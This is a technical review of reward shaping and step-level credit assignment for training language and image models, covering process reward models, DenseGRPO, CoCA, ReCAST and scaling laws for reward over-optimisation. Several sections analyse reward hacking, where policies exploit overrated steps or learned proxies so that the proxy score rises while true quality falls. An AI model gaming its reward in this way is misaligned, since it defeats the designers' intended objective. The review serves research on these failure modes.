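Agrawal and colleagues train the scorer to compare a correct and an incorrect next step after the same text. To create more comparisons, they take later steps from the same solution and label them as incorrect next steps at an earlier point. This repair lowered the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but a policy searching for overrated steps would still find many. The added comparisons may also teach the scorer to penalise valid shortcuts, because a later step can be mathematically correct even when it skips some working.

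*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a second model to generate difficult examples. That model corrupts correct steps and earns reward when the scorer accepts the result, while the scorer learns to catch the errors. This should help with mistakes that resemble the generated ones, but it may not help with empty replies, which contain no corrupted step.

### Removing what the scorer added

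*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two general methods that convert an arbitrary bonus into one that preserves the best policy. The original version of the first method, generalized reward matching, must subtract each bonus exactly once, either at the step where it is earned or later. The reward-to-go then differs from the base reward-to-go only by bonuses already earned, which act as a baseline.

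The version for language models subtracts the answer's average PRM score from every step:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − F̄,

where Fₜ is the score for step t and F̄ is the average over the answer. The new scores always add up to zero, so total returns rank answers exactly as the base reward does. But this version drops the condition about timing, because the average includes scores from later steps.

The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to training on the reward-to-go. Suppose four steps have PRM scores of 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the model is choosing the fifth and last step. A correct ending earns a base reward of 1 but has a PRM score of −1, while a wrong ending earns 0 and has a PRM score of 1. The five scores average −0.2 with the correct ending and 0.2 with the wrong one. Subtracting the average from the last step's score gives −0.8 for the correct ending and 0.8 for the wrong one. Adding the base reward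 gives a reward-to-go of 0.2 for the correct ending and 0.8 for the wrong one, so training favours the wrong ending, although the total returns are still 1 and 0.

The second method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes the bonus only when it would reverse a preference. Let U be the total PRM score an answer earns from the current step onwards, and let U* be the highest such total among correct answers, or zero if that is higher. ADOPS adds

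- min(0, 1 + U* − U − ε) if the answer is wrong
- max(0, U* − U) if the answer is correct,

where ε is a tiny positive number. For example, suppose two correct answers have PRM totals of 3 and 1, and a wrong answer has a total of 7. ADOPS raises the second correct answer's total to 3 and lowers the wrong answer's to just under 4. With the base reward of 1, both correct answers earn 4 and the wrong one slightly less.

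That near-tie preserves the best policy only if there is no drift penalty. In the earlier example of a terse, correct answer and a polished, wrong one, a lead of 1 point gave the correct answer an 88% share. A lead of ε would cut that share to about 50%.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested the methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 stored answers to 5,750 questions, with each reasoning line labeled 1 or −1. They checked which answers to each question had the highest total return. In the table, a false positive is a wrong answer that ranks first, and a false negative is a correct answer that doesn't. The percentages are shares of all answers.

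| Reward | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM labels | 3.2 | 44.8 |
| Delta | 13.5 | 0.6 |
| Generalized reward matching | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ADOPS | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first row is useful evidence that summed labels often rank a correct answer below another answer to the same question. The zeros are much less informative because they follow from the algebra, and training on the base reward alone would also produce them. The study ranks stored answers and trains no model, so it can't show whether either method speeds up learning or resists a policy that searches for weaknesses.

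Delta's false positives also depend on the weights. Its total reward includes the first step's label, so with a base reward of 1 for a correct answer, a wrong answer with a good first step scores 1 and a correct answer with a bad first step scores 0. With a base reward of 5, as in Gao and colleagues' training, the totals are 1 and 4, so no wrong answer can outrank a correct one.

### ADOPS in a video game

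ADOPS comes from work on exploration. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long sequences of moves before an agent scores. The agent received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. One critic estimated its future game score, and another estimated its future bonuses. If an action looked worse than average for the game score, ADOPS reduced its bonus until the action also looked worse overall. If the action looked at least as good as average, ADOPS increased its bonus where necessary.

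The formula uses these estimates in place of the unknown optimal values. The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve. Unlike potential-based shaping, ADOPS lets the total bonus depend on the agent's actions, so the bonus can still guide the choice of action as long as it doesn't change which action is best.

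Generalized reward matching did significantly worse than the unmodified bonus in this game. One version, which subtracts all bonuses at the end of the episode, never scored. With discounting, a late subtraction has to be much larger than the original bonus. If γ is 0.99, cancelling a 1-point bonus 1,000 steps later means subtracting about 23,000 points. PIES, which fades the bonus out, started well but got worse as the bonus approached zero.

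Over 20 runs, a version of ADOPS that phased in the correction during training beat the unmodified bonus (p = 0.038). This is moderate evidence that a bonus can still help when it is corrected to preserve the best policy. The repayment problem disappears in language models when γ is 1, but we can learn little from this experiment about learned scores for reasoning steps.

### Training runs from 2026

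The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at selecting answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Two later sets of training runs also support different conclusions.

PROGRS, the method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), combines step scores into one score per answer. It then subtracts the average score of the wrong answers to a problem from each wrong answer's score and leaves the scores of correct answers unchanged. In one example, a fluent but wrong solution scored 0.736 and the wrong answers to that problem averaged 0.643, so the solution kept a bonus of only 0.093.

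A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PROGRS, using eight sampled answers per problem, scored 74.9% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Without the subtraction, it scored 67.8%. Training on final answers alone gave 68.4%, or 69.7% with 16 sampled answers. With four sampled answers, PROGRS gave 74.1%, while adding rewards for each step gave 65.7%.

The subtraction applies only to wrong answers, so it widens the gap between correct and wrong ones, much as a larger reward for correctness would. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue instead that it reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, which would be true if they subtracted the same number from every answer. Their own comparison supports the wider gap as the explanation, since subtracting one average from all answers reached only 63.8%. PROGRS therefore seems to work largely by preventing the PRM from outweighing the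 base reward. It also gives every token in an answer the same credit, so its success isn't evidence for scoring individual steps.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, ran 1,668 experiments on six small models and measured the computation the dense reward required. Their main method cuts each answer into six segments and samples four continuations at each cut to estimate the chance of success. The reward for each segment is the change in this estimate. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the dense reward beat plain GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. The dense reward finished 14.3 points behind with the same number of tokens and 7.8 points behind with the same training time. In a separate test with longer answers, none of four dense-reward variants beat plain GRPO in the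 same training time.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues subtracted each answer's average dense reward so that its rewards summed to zero, as generalized reward matching does for language models, but they credited each segment with only its own reward. With low weights, accuracy was equivalent to plain GRPO's within 3 points. With a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower than plain GRPO's. A zero sum therefore doesn't protect training when segments are credited separately. The update still pointed almost exactly in the direction that separate samples indicated would raise accuracy, so a bad potential was not to blame. However, the policy moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as in the low-weight runs.

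The two studies' results may differ because their scores contain different information. PROGRS used a 7-billion-parameter PRM to train a much smaller model, so the PRM could supply knowledge that the policy lacked. When the policy also had 7 billion parameters, PROGRS and an outcome-only baseline each did best on three of the six benchmarks. Singh and colleagues estimated success from the policy's own continuations, which can improve credit assignment but can't add outside knowledge. The PROGRS comparison also didn't count the compute used to run the PRM.

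A learned critic took the least compute of the sources of step credit that Singh and colleagues tried. It predicted success from the policy's internal activations and needed no continuations. When each segment was credited with the change in the prediction, accuracy was 0.4 points below plain GRPO for the same number of tokens, a difference within the noise. When the prediction was used only as a baseline, accuracy was 0.7 points higher. Fitting the critic added almost a quarter to training time, and with equal training time, the two versions were 1.2 and 0.7 points below plain GRPO.

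## Image models: crediting single denoising steps

Because an image model takes a fixed number of denoising steps, it can't gain extra reward by adding more. However, its intermediate states are partly noise, so they are harder to score than a half-written solution, which is still readable text.

### Scoring a picture that is still partly noise

Reward models for images learn from finished pictures. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) points out that a noisy intermediate state lacks the clean visual information they need, so only the score of the final image is reliable. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, work out which information is missing at each stage. Flow-matching models are close relatives of diffusion models. Their state at time t is a mixture of 1 − t parts image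 and t parts noise, and t falls from 1 to 0 during generation. For patterns of spatial frequency k, the ratio of signal power to noise power is proportional to

((1 − t)/t)² · 1/|k|^α,

where α is a positive constant. Low frequencies make up the layout and high frequencies the fine detail, so the layout emerges first. For example, if the layout has ten times the power of full-strength noise, it draws level with the noise at t = 0.76. A texture with a hundredth of the noise's power draws level only at t = 0.09.

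One solution is to train a network to judge noisy images. Ziyi Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with TDPO, which learns a critic that gives each denoising step its own reward. In *DenseGRPO* (2026), Deng, Yan and colleagues object that such a critic requires extra training and adapts poorly to other tasks.

A solution that takes less computation is to estimate the clean image and score the estimate. The image model already predicts the noise at every step, so subtracting this prediction gives an image that an ordinary reward model can score. This image estimates the average of all the clean images that the noisy one could have come from. If the noisy image doesn't yet determine whether a cat sits on the left or the right of a sofa, the average contains two faint cats. A reward model may score it badly even if every possible finished image would be good.

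### DenseGRPO step by step

A flow-matching model normally generates images deterministically, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. Flow-GRPO (2025) adds noise at each step during training to provide the randomness that reinforcement learning needs. It scores only the final image and gives every step that produced it the same GRPO advantage.

DenseGRPO keeps the noisy sampling but uses the deterministic sampler to score intermediate images:

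1. The model generates 24 images for a prompt, each in ten noisy steps.
2. The program takes every intermediate image, finishes it without adding noise, and scores the result with the ordinary reward model. Let Rₜ be this score when t steps remain.
3. The step from t to t − 1 earns the gain Rₜ₋₁ − Rₜ.
4. At each timestep, the program subtracts the average gain of the 24 images and divides by their standard deviation.

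The table shows the gains for an invented image with three steps.

| Step | Finished score before | Finished score after | Own gain | All remaining gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

The three gains add up to 0.30, the final score of 0.80 minus the initial 0.50. The initial score depends on the starting noise, which the policy doesn't control, so the total ranks policies exactly as the final score does if one fixed version of the model finishes all the images. Adding potential-based shaping to the final score produces the same gains, with the finished score as the potential and a final potential of zero.

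The invariance theorem would cover training on the last column, but Deng and colleagues train each step only on its own gain, which is equivalent to setting λ to 0. Their method penalises the second step in the example even though the image improved from there to the end. By the bias formula, setting λ to 0 also means that the credit for a step includes the whole error in the finished score after that step.

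Savani and colleagues developed a very similar method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO. They argue that giving every step the final score can reinforce early mistakes that later steps correct. As with text, these crediting errors average out over many samples, so uniform credit mainly adds noise.

Deng and colleagues reward each step's gain in score instead of the score it reaches, Rₜ₋₁, because they argue that rewarding the scores would favour high-scoring intermediate estimates over a high-scoring final image. But Rₜ is known before the step begins, so subtracting it changes only the baseline. When each step receives credit only for its own result, both versions have the same expected gradient before normalisation, and the objection applies to both. Deng and colleagues also tried crediting steps with Rₜ₋₁ alone, and this too beat Flow-GRPO.

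Savani and colleagues justify one-step credit with a result about greedy optimisation, which says that maximising immediate gains is nearly optimal if the score never falls between steps and the gains shrink as more steps are taken. They did not formally check whether their rewards meet these conditions. The average gain does shrink, but one example image's score drops sharply at t = 0.71 before recovering, so the first condition seems to fail. Near-optimality is also a weaker guarantee than the one the invariance theorem gives.

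The two methods normalise gains differently. Suppose the gains typically vary by 0.1 at an early step and by 0.01 at a late one. DenseGRPO normalises each timestep separately, so both steps have the same influence on training, and the rescaling breaks the cancellation between their gains. Savani and colleagues use a single average and standard deviation for all steps and images, which keeps early gains larger and avoids amplifying noise in the late ones. Subtracting a common average can't favour longer episodes, because every image has the same number of steps.

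### What the deterministic finish estimates

The true value of an intermediate image is its average final score over all noisy continuations. DenseGRPO replaces this average with the score of one continuation without noise. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, also use a continuation without noise. They argue that it represents an average over the noisy outcomes because the noisy and noise-free samplers produce the same distribution of images at each noise level.

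However, the distributions match only when we pool all starting points. From one particular intermediate image, the deterministic continuation can score much higher or lower than the average noisy continuation. The match also requires very small steps, and training uses only ten steps. Savani and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO's sampler leaves its images noisy, which makes the reward model less reliable.

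For example, suppose a step can lead to intermediate image A or B. Without added noise, A finishes with a score of 0.9 and B with 0.8. With added noise, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.7, because A contains small lettering that the noise often spoils. DenseGRPO gives more credit to the step towards A, even though the step towards B has the higher average full return.

This error may be useful in practice. After training, Deng and colleagues generate images with the deterministic sampler, under which A is better. The potential can therefore better reflect what users will see than the base reward, which scores noisy samples.

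Deng and colleagues checked the finished scores by plotting them over the course of generation. The scores stayed close to the final ones, and the images kept roughly the same ranking throughout. This is encouraging, but training uses the differences between successive scores, which are much harder to estimate. If two scores are 23.0 and 23.1 and each could be off by 0.1, both are accurate to within half a percent, but the true gain could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. The stable ranking may also not be typical, since the curves Savani and colleagues plotted often crossed.

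Another of Deng and colleagues' plots shows that, with Flow-GRPO's usual noise setting, every sampled image had a negative gain at the second-to-last step. This suggests a systematic error, because gains measured with the true value function would average zero from any state. Finishing the images deterministically probably overestimated the reward the noisy policy could achieve from there. Subtracting the group's average removes the part of the overestimate that all the images share, but not the part that varies between images.

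Deng and colleagues instead concluded that the sampler was adding too much noise. Before training, they adjusted the noise at each timestep, raising it slightly when positive and negative gains were about equally common and lowering it otherwise. Lowering the noise brings the noisy policy closer to the deterministic one, which should make the potential more accurate. The adjustment improved results, although DenseGRPO also beat Flow-GRPO without it.

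### DenseGRPO's results

Deng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards. The first, GenEval, checks whether a picture contains the requested objects, with the right counts, colours and positions. The second uses a text-recognition program to check the spelling of words in the picture. The third, PickScore, is a model trained on human preferences.

| Reward used for training | Before training | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO |
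|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 24.64 |

The PickScore gain is the most convincing, because the other two scores were already near their maximum of 1. But its size depends on the set-up. With a much weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, Tong and colleagues' own Flow-GRPO run reached 24.02, more than half way from 23.31 to 24.64. DenseGRPO also drifted slightly further than Flow-GRPO did, which may account for part of its lead.

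The most informative experiment varied the number of denoising steps used to finish each intermediate image. Using a single step did worse than Flow-GRPO's sparse reward, and using more steps improved the results. Using all the remaining steps worked best, even when training time was equal. This adds computation, since finishing the starting noise and the nine intermediate images takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 extra steps for each image. Twenty training updates took 19 GPU hours when using all the remaining steps and 11 when using one.

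The experiment shows that this method depends heavily on accuracy, but it doesn't separate the noise from the bias that poor finishes cause.

A higher training reward did not always come with better pictures. On the compositional task, GenEval rose from 0.95 with Flow-GRPO to 0.97 with DenseGRPO, but the image-quality score DeQA fell from 4.01 to 3.83. In Deng and colleagues' own evaluation of both models, the score from UnifiedReward, a general learned reward model, fell from 3.18 to 3.03, below the 3.06 measured before any training. An aesthetic score rose slightly, from 5.25 to 5.33.

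Deng and colleagues suggest that a more precise training signal also makes it easier to overfit the reward model. The base reward rose, so the loss of quality comes from the specification gap rather than from step credit that opposed it. After training on PickScore, DeQA also fell, from 4.22 to 4.06, but the aesthetic score rose from 5.92 to 6.35 and the other preference scores held steady or improved.

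### Turning points

Tong and colleagues' method, TP-GRPO, uses the same gains as DenseGRPO but credits each turning point with the sum of its own gain and all later gains. A turning point is a step where the finished score starts to move in the same direction as its overall change from start to end. The first step is credited the same way if its gain has the same sign as the overall change. In the three-step example, the credits become 0.30, −0.10 and 0.20, which add up to 0.40 instead of 0.30.

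The remaining gains are an unbiased form of credit if every step receives them. TP-GRPO, however, decides which steps receive them after seeing how the image turned out, and this introduces a bias. Suppose the previous step lowered the finished score from 0.5 to 0.4, and the model can now take one of two steps:

- A safe step raises the score to 0.6, where it stays.
- A risky step raises the score to 0.5, after which the final score is equally likely to be 1 or 0.

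The safe step is better on average, and its credit is 0.2. If the risky step ends well, it counts as a turning point and gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If it ends badly, the overall change is negative, so the step doesn't count as a turning point and gets its own gain of 0.1. The risky step's average credit is therefore 0.35, although its average improvement is 0.1. Training favours it over the safe step as a result. The finished scores are exact in this example, so the selection rule causes all of the bias.

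Tong and colleagues keep equal numbers of positive and negative replacements in each batch. This prevents one sign from dominating but doesn't correct the credit for a particular step. Turning points are fairly rare, at about four to six in every 36 samples, which limits the effect of any wrong credit.

The table compares Flow-GRPO with the stricter version of TP-GRPO, which counts a step as a turning point only if the later steps also continue in the same direction.

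| Reward used for training | Flow-GRPO | TP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.967 | 0.973 |
| Text accuracy | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| PickScore | 24.02 | 24.67 |

On the compositional task, DeQA rose from 3.86 to 3.98, so training on gains doesn't always reduce quality as it did with DenseGRPO. In runs without a drift penalty, TP-GRPO needed about 700 updates to match the PickScore that Flow-GRPO reached after 2,300, and it stayed ahead when both had the same training time. These comparisons support gain-based credit in general, but they don't show that treating turning points specially helps, because the main results don't include a run with the same gains and without that treatment.

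### Credit by similarity to the final image

*CoCA* (Liao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) scores only the finished image, then divides that score among the denoising steps. It measures the cosine similarity between the internal representations of each intermediate state and the final one, and gives each step a share of the score in proportion to how much the step increased that similarity. If the similarity rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.8 and then to 1, the three steps get 50%, 30% and 20% of the score. To reduce noise, *CoCA* averages the similarity over windows of five steps.

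A large share means that a step did much to form this particular image, whether the image is good or bad. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the share is not a causal measure of the step's contribution.

They claim that dividing the score among the steps leaves the expected policy gradient unbiased. The shares add up to 1, so every image keeps its original total, and the claim is true if every step receives credit for that total. But their gradient formula credits a step only with its own share and later ones. To justify leaving out the earlier shares, they state that the reward at each step "only depends on past decisions". This is wrong, because both the score and the similarity depend on the finished image. A later choice can therefore move credit to earlier steps, as in the example where the better last token, x, earned less than y. Their formula for the normalised training signal departs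 further from the total, because it gives each step only its own share.

A fixed schedule would avoid this problem, as an even split does for answers of equal length. Liao and colleagues tested schedules that favour early steps. A mild one helped slightly and a steep one hurt, but similarity-based shares worked better than all of them. Adapting the shares to each image therefore seems useful, but it also makes the bias possible.

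In their main experiments, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on each of four rewards. The table gives scores on prompts not used in training. DDPO is a policy-gradient method that uses only the final score.

| Reward | Before training | DDPO | Even shares | TDPO | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.63 | 6.83 | 6.77 | 7.27 | 7.41 |
| PickScore | 21.67 | 21.81 | 21.85 | 21.96 | 22.27 |
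| ImageReward | 0.53 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.32 |
| HPSv2 | 27.69 | 28.44 | 28.37 | 28.61 | 29.15 |

CoCA did best on all four rewards and learned 25–100% faster for the same number of reward-model queries. Splitting the reward evenly across steps did about as well as using the final score alone, or slightly worse, so the improvement comes from the similarity weights and not from spreading the reward out. The settings list a single random seed, so the consistency across rewards is stronger evidence than any one difference. TDPO's learned critic beat DDPO on three of the four rewards.

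When Liao and colleagues replaced similarity with the reward model's score for the predicted clean image at each step, the aesthetic score on unseen prompts fell from 7.41 to 6.56, below DDPO's 6.83. They conclude that reward models do not work well on noisy intermediate predictions. Deng and colleagues' one-step finish also did worse than a sparse reward, so there is evidence of the same problem from two different models and training methods. DenseGRPO's better results with a full finish suggest that intermediate scores can work if the program first produces a clean enough image.

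CoCA's advantage was smaller with DanceGRPO, another version of GRPO for image models. CoCA raised the HPSv2 score from 37.13 to 37.20 when HPSv2 was the only training reward, and from 32.47 to 33.84 when the model also trained on a measure of how well the image matches the prompt. Deng and colleagues also adapted CoCA to Flow-GRPO and got a PickScore of 23.63, above Flow-GRPO's 23.31 but well below DenseGRPO's 24.64.

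Liao and colleagues warn that CoCA tends to change the overall structure of images quickly, which can oversaturate and oversharpen them. Biased credit could contribute to this, but they did not test whether it does.

### Several rewards at different times

A designer who trains on several rewards can also ask when each of them should count. In Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, the weight of a reward depends on the timestep, although the program still scores only finished images. At timestep t, the model trains on

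rₜ = Σᵢ T · Wᵢₜ · rᵢ(final image),

where T is the number of timesteps and Wᵢₜ is the weight of reward i at that step. The weights of each reward add up to a total that the user chooses, and every timestep has the same total weight. With only one reward, these two rules make all the weights equal, so the method changes nothing.

To choose the weights, Chen and colleagues estimate how well each reward can distinguish high-scoring images from the model's usual output at each noise level. They take images from a stronger generator, add noise, finish each one 16 times with the model being trained, and average the scores. This average estimates the noisy image's value more directly than a single deterministic finish. They compute the weights once, before training. A ten-step estimate takes about 15 GPU hours and costs $35 in fees for the stronger generator.

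The method gives a reward more weight at steps where the reward's ability to distinguish images increases most. These increases add up to the total ability at the clean image, so the telescoping sum measures information rather than reward. The text and composition checks gained most of this ability at noisy steps, once the layout had emerged. PickScore and HPSv2 gained it more evenly over time.

The weights are fixed, so later choices can't move credit between steps. But the best image can still differ from step to step, even if each reward keeps its total weight. Suppose there are two steps, and text and beauty count equally overall. The early step weights them 80% to 20%, and the late step 20% to 80%. Image A scores 1 for text and 0.4 for beauty, while image B scores 0.5 and 1. B scores higher with equal weights (0.75 to 0.70), but A scores higher with the early step's weights (0.88 to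 0.60).

Chen and colleagues compared ReCAST with constant weights in two settings, each with five choices of reward totals and three random seeds. When text accuracy was one of the rewards, the combined training score was higher with ReCAST than with constant weights (2.920 versus 2.867), and ReCAST won 11 of 15 matched comparisons. When GenEval replaced text accuracy, the two methods tied.

ReCAST had higher average scores in both settings on four judges not used in training. In the GenEval setting, however, it won only 9 or 10 of the 15 comparisons on each judge, and the results varied widely between seeds. The evidence for better general quality is therefore modest, but the improvement was not limited to the training rewards.

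### What each method preserves

The table compares the methods with training on the final score alone, before any normalisation.

| Method | Credit for one step | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | The final score | The expected gradient |
| TDPO | A learned critic's estimate | The expected gradient only if the critic is accurate |
| DenseGRPO, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO | The step's own gain | The ranking of total returns, but the expected gradient only if the finished scores are accurate |
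| TP-GRPO | The step's own gain, or all remaining gains at a turning point | Neither the total nor the expected gradient |
| CoCA | A share of the final score | The total, but not the expected gradient |
| ReCAST | A mix of final scores that depends on the timestep | The total weight of each reward and of each timestep |

A run that credited every step with all the gains from that step onward would help explain why the gain-based methods work. Comparing it with DenseGRPO would show how much of the improvement comes from a better baseline and how much from ignoring later steps. TP-GRPO already computes these gains, but neither Deng and colleagues nor Tong and colleagues report a run that uses them at every step.

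## When the base reward is itself a learned proxy

When DenseGRPO trained an image model on compositional prompts, the training score rose while a separate image-quality score fell. Assigning credit to each step more accurately could not have prevented this, because potential-based shaping preserves the base reward, including any mistakes made by a learned model that supplies it.

In the earlier example, a learned scorer rated a terse, correct answer 0.2 and a polished, wrong one 0.9. When a checker supplied the base reward, exact shaping kept those ratings from affecting which answer was best. If the scorer supplies the base reward instead, the wrong answer earns 0.7 more than the correct one, and exact shaping preserves that difference for any potential.

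### From "policy-invariant" to "safe"

Chan and colleagues write that their proof leaves "no danger of objective mismatch". The objective they mean is the reward model's score. To conclude that dense credit is also safe for the intended objective, we need three premises:

1. The dense credit preserves the base reward, which many of the methods above fail to do.
2. The base reward ranks policies as the designers would.
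3. Getting closer to the base reward's optimum, or getting there sooner, does no harm.

The theorem supports only the first of these. If the base reward ranks policies wrongly, faster progress towards its optimum may take the policy further from the intended objective.

A learned reward is unlikely to rank every policy correctly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2022 result that, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward, two rewards must rank all policies in the same order if no change of policy is to raise one while lowering the other. Exact shaping preserves this order, and so does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Almost any other error in a reward model changes the order, so some change of policy raises the model's score while making the answers worse.

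*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) adds a second learned score, Φ(x, y), to a learned base reward, where x is the prompt and y is the finished answer. This addition can change which policy is best, although Chu concludes that it doesn't, because the score can be written as a sum of potential differences over the tokens. Without discounting, that sum is the potential of the finished answer minus the potential of the prompt. Nothing sets the finished answer's potential to zero, so the added score differs between answers.

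The way Chu trains the added score points to the same conclusion. The main training loss falls when the combined reward ranks preferred answers above rejected ones. True shaping would add the same amount to both answers and could not change their ranking. GRPO would also cancel that amount when it subtracts the group average. Chu reports that the method raised GRPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 84.3% to 90.8%, so if the gain is real, it comes from a changed reward. The new reward may well be better, but the theorem is not evidence that it is. Chu's other measurements are more relevant to that question. The trained model's wording became more varied, and a GPT-4 judge scored it higher for honesty and safety.

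### Over-optimisation

Pushing a learned reward too far is usually called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for many human judgements. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

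The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. They described the gold reward in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. This divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is to write each answer than the initial model. The fitted curves were

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for PPO,

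where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for PPO. By these formulas, all the improvement is gone once the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, or about 7.4 times for PPO.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy acted like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance from the start. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

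Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve for PPO also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

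### Limits on data and on judges

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much its trainers know about people's preferences. Aouad and colleagues model the choice of an answer as picking from many candidates whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the limit from the data takes over at a divergence of about 7.6. Raising pM to a million moves this point to about 14.5 and raises the largest possible gain by only 38%.

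They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Across 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve in √(log M) explained about 95–99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted about as well. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so they did not measure how often real training runs reach the peak.

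The bound applies to any policy that uses the comparisons, whatever the training method. Better step credit can therefore help a policy reach the bound with fewer samples, but can't raise it. Step scores could raise it only by adding information about what people want, such as human labels for individual steps. Under exact shaping with the full reward-to-go, even that information would cancel out of the expected gradient.

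A more accurate reward model isn't always better to train on. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models to judge short stories. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a judge chose one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one. Some judges reasoned before answering and others gave only a verdict. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold ratings in Elo points, which are calculated from wins in paired comparisons.

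The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak gold ratings. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges. In one run, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501, below the 542 that another policy reached with an untrained judge. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

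The gold model was also a verdict-only judge, which may have favoured the verdict-only side. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, close to an even split. High gold ratings also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line. The experiment is therefore better evidence that accuracy on fixed examples can mislead than that judges shouldn't reason.

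The effect of policy size is unclear. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier findings that more capable agents often exploit a faulty reward more. It also cites a finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, while the two smallest policies peaked near the end of a roughly 460-step run.

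### Whether denser credit speeds up over-optimisation

Under exact shaping with the full reward-to-go, a good potential helps mainly by reducing noise. With less noise, a policy can raise the proxy score further in the same number of updates. If the gold reward peaks at a certain proxy score and then declines, the policy reaches the peak and the decline sooner. A team that chose its number of training steps from sparse-reward runs would then stop too late.

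Chan and colleagues write that their method could worsen over-fitting to the reward model because it improves optimisation of that model's score. They did not see more over-optimisation than with the final score alone, but say they had not explored the question fully.

Better credit assignment may also reduce the problem. Noisy updates change the policy in ways unrelated to reward, so a policy trained with better credit assignment might reach the same score while staying closer to the initial model. Chan and colleagues found that attention shares gave a higher reward than the final score alone at almost every KL divergence. Cao and colleagues found the same for Shapley values and argue that the improvements are therefore genuine.

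Both comparisons, though, use the proxy score as the reward. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a drift penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, with no measurable gain in the gold reward. The trade-off between proxy score and drift can therefore improve without the answers getting better.

Judgements from other models are stronger evidence. Cao and colleagues' method raised the average learned score of summaries by 2.75 points. Under the usual preference model, a summary with that lead would win about 94% of comparisons, but the language-model judge preferred the new summaries only 61% of the time. The summaries improved, but by less than the learned score suggests. We can't treat the whole difference as over-optimisation, because the scores may be on a different scale and the judge is noisy.

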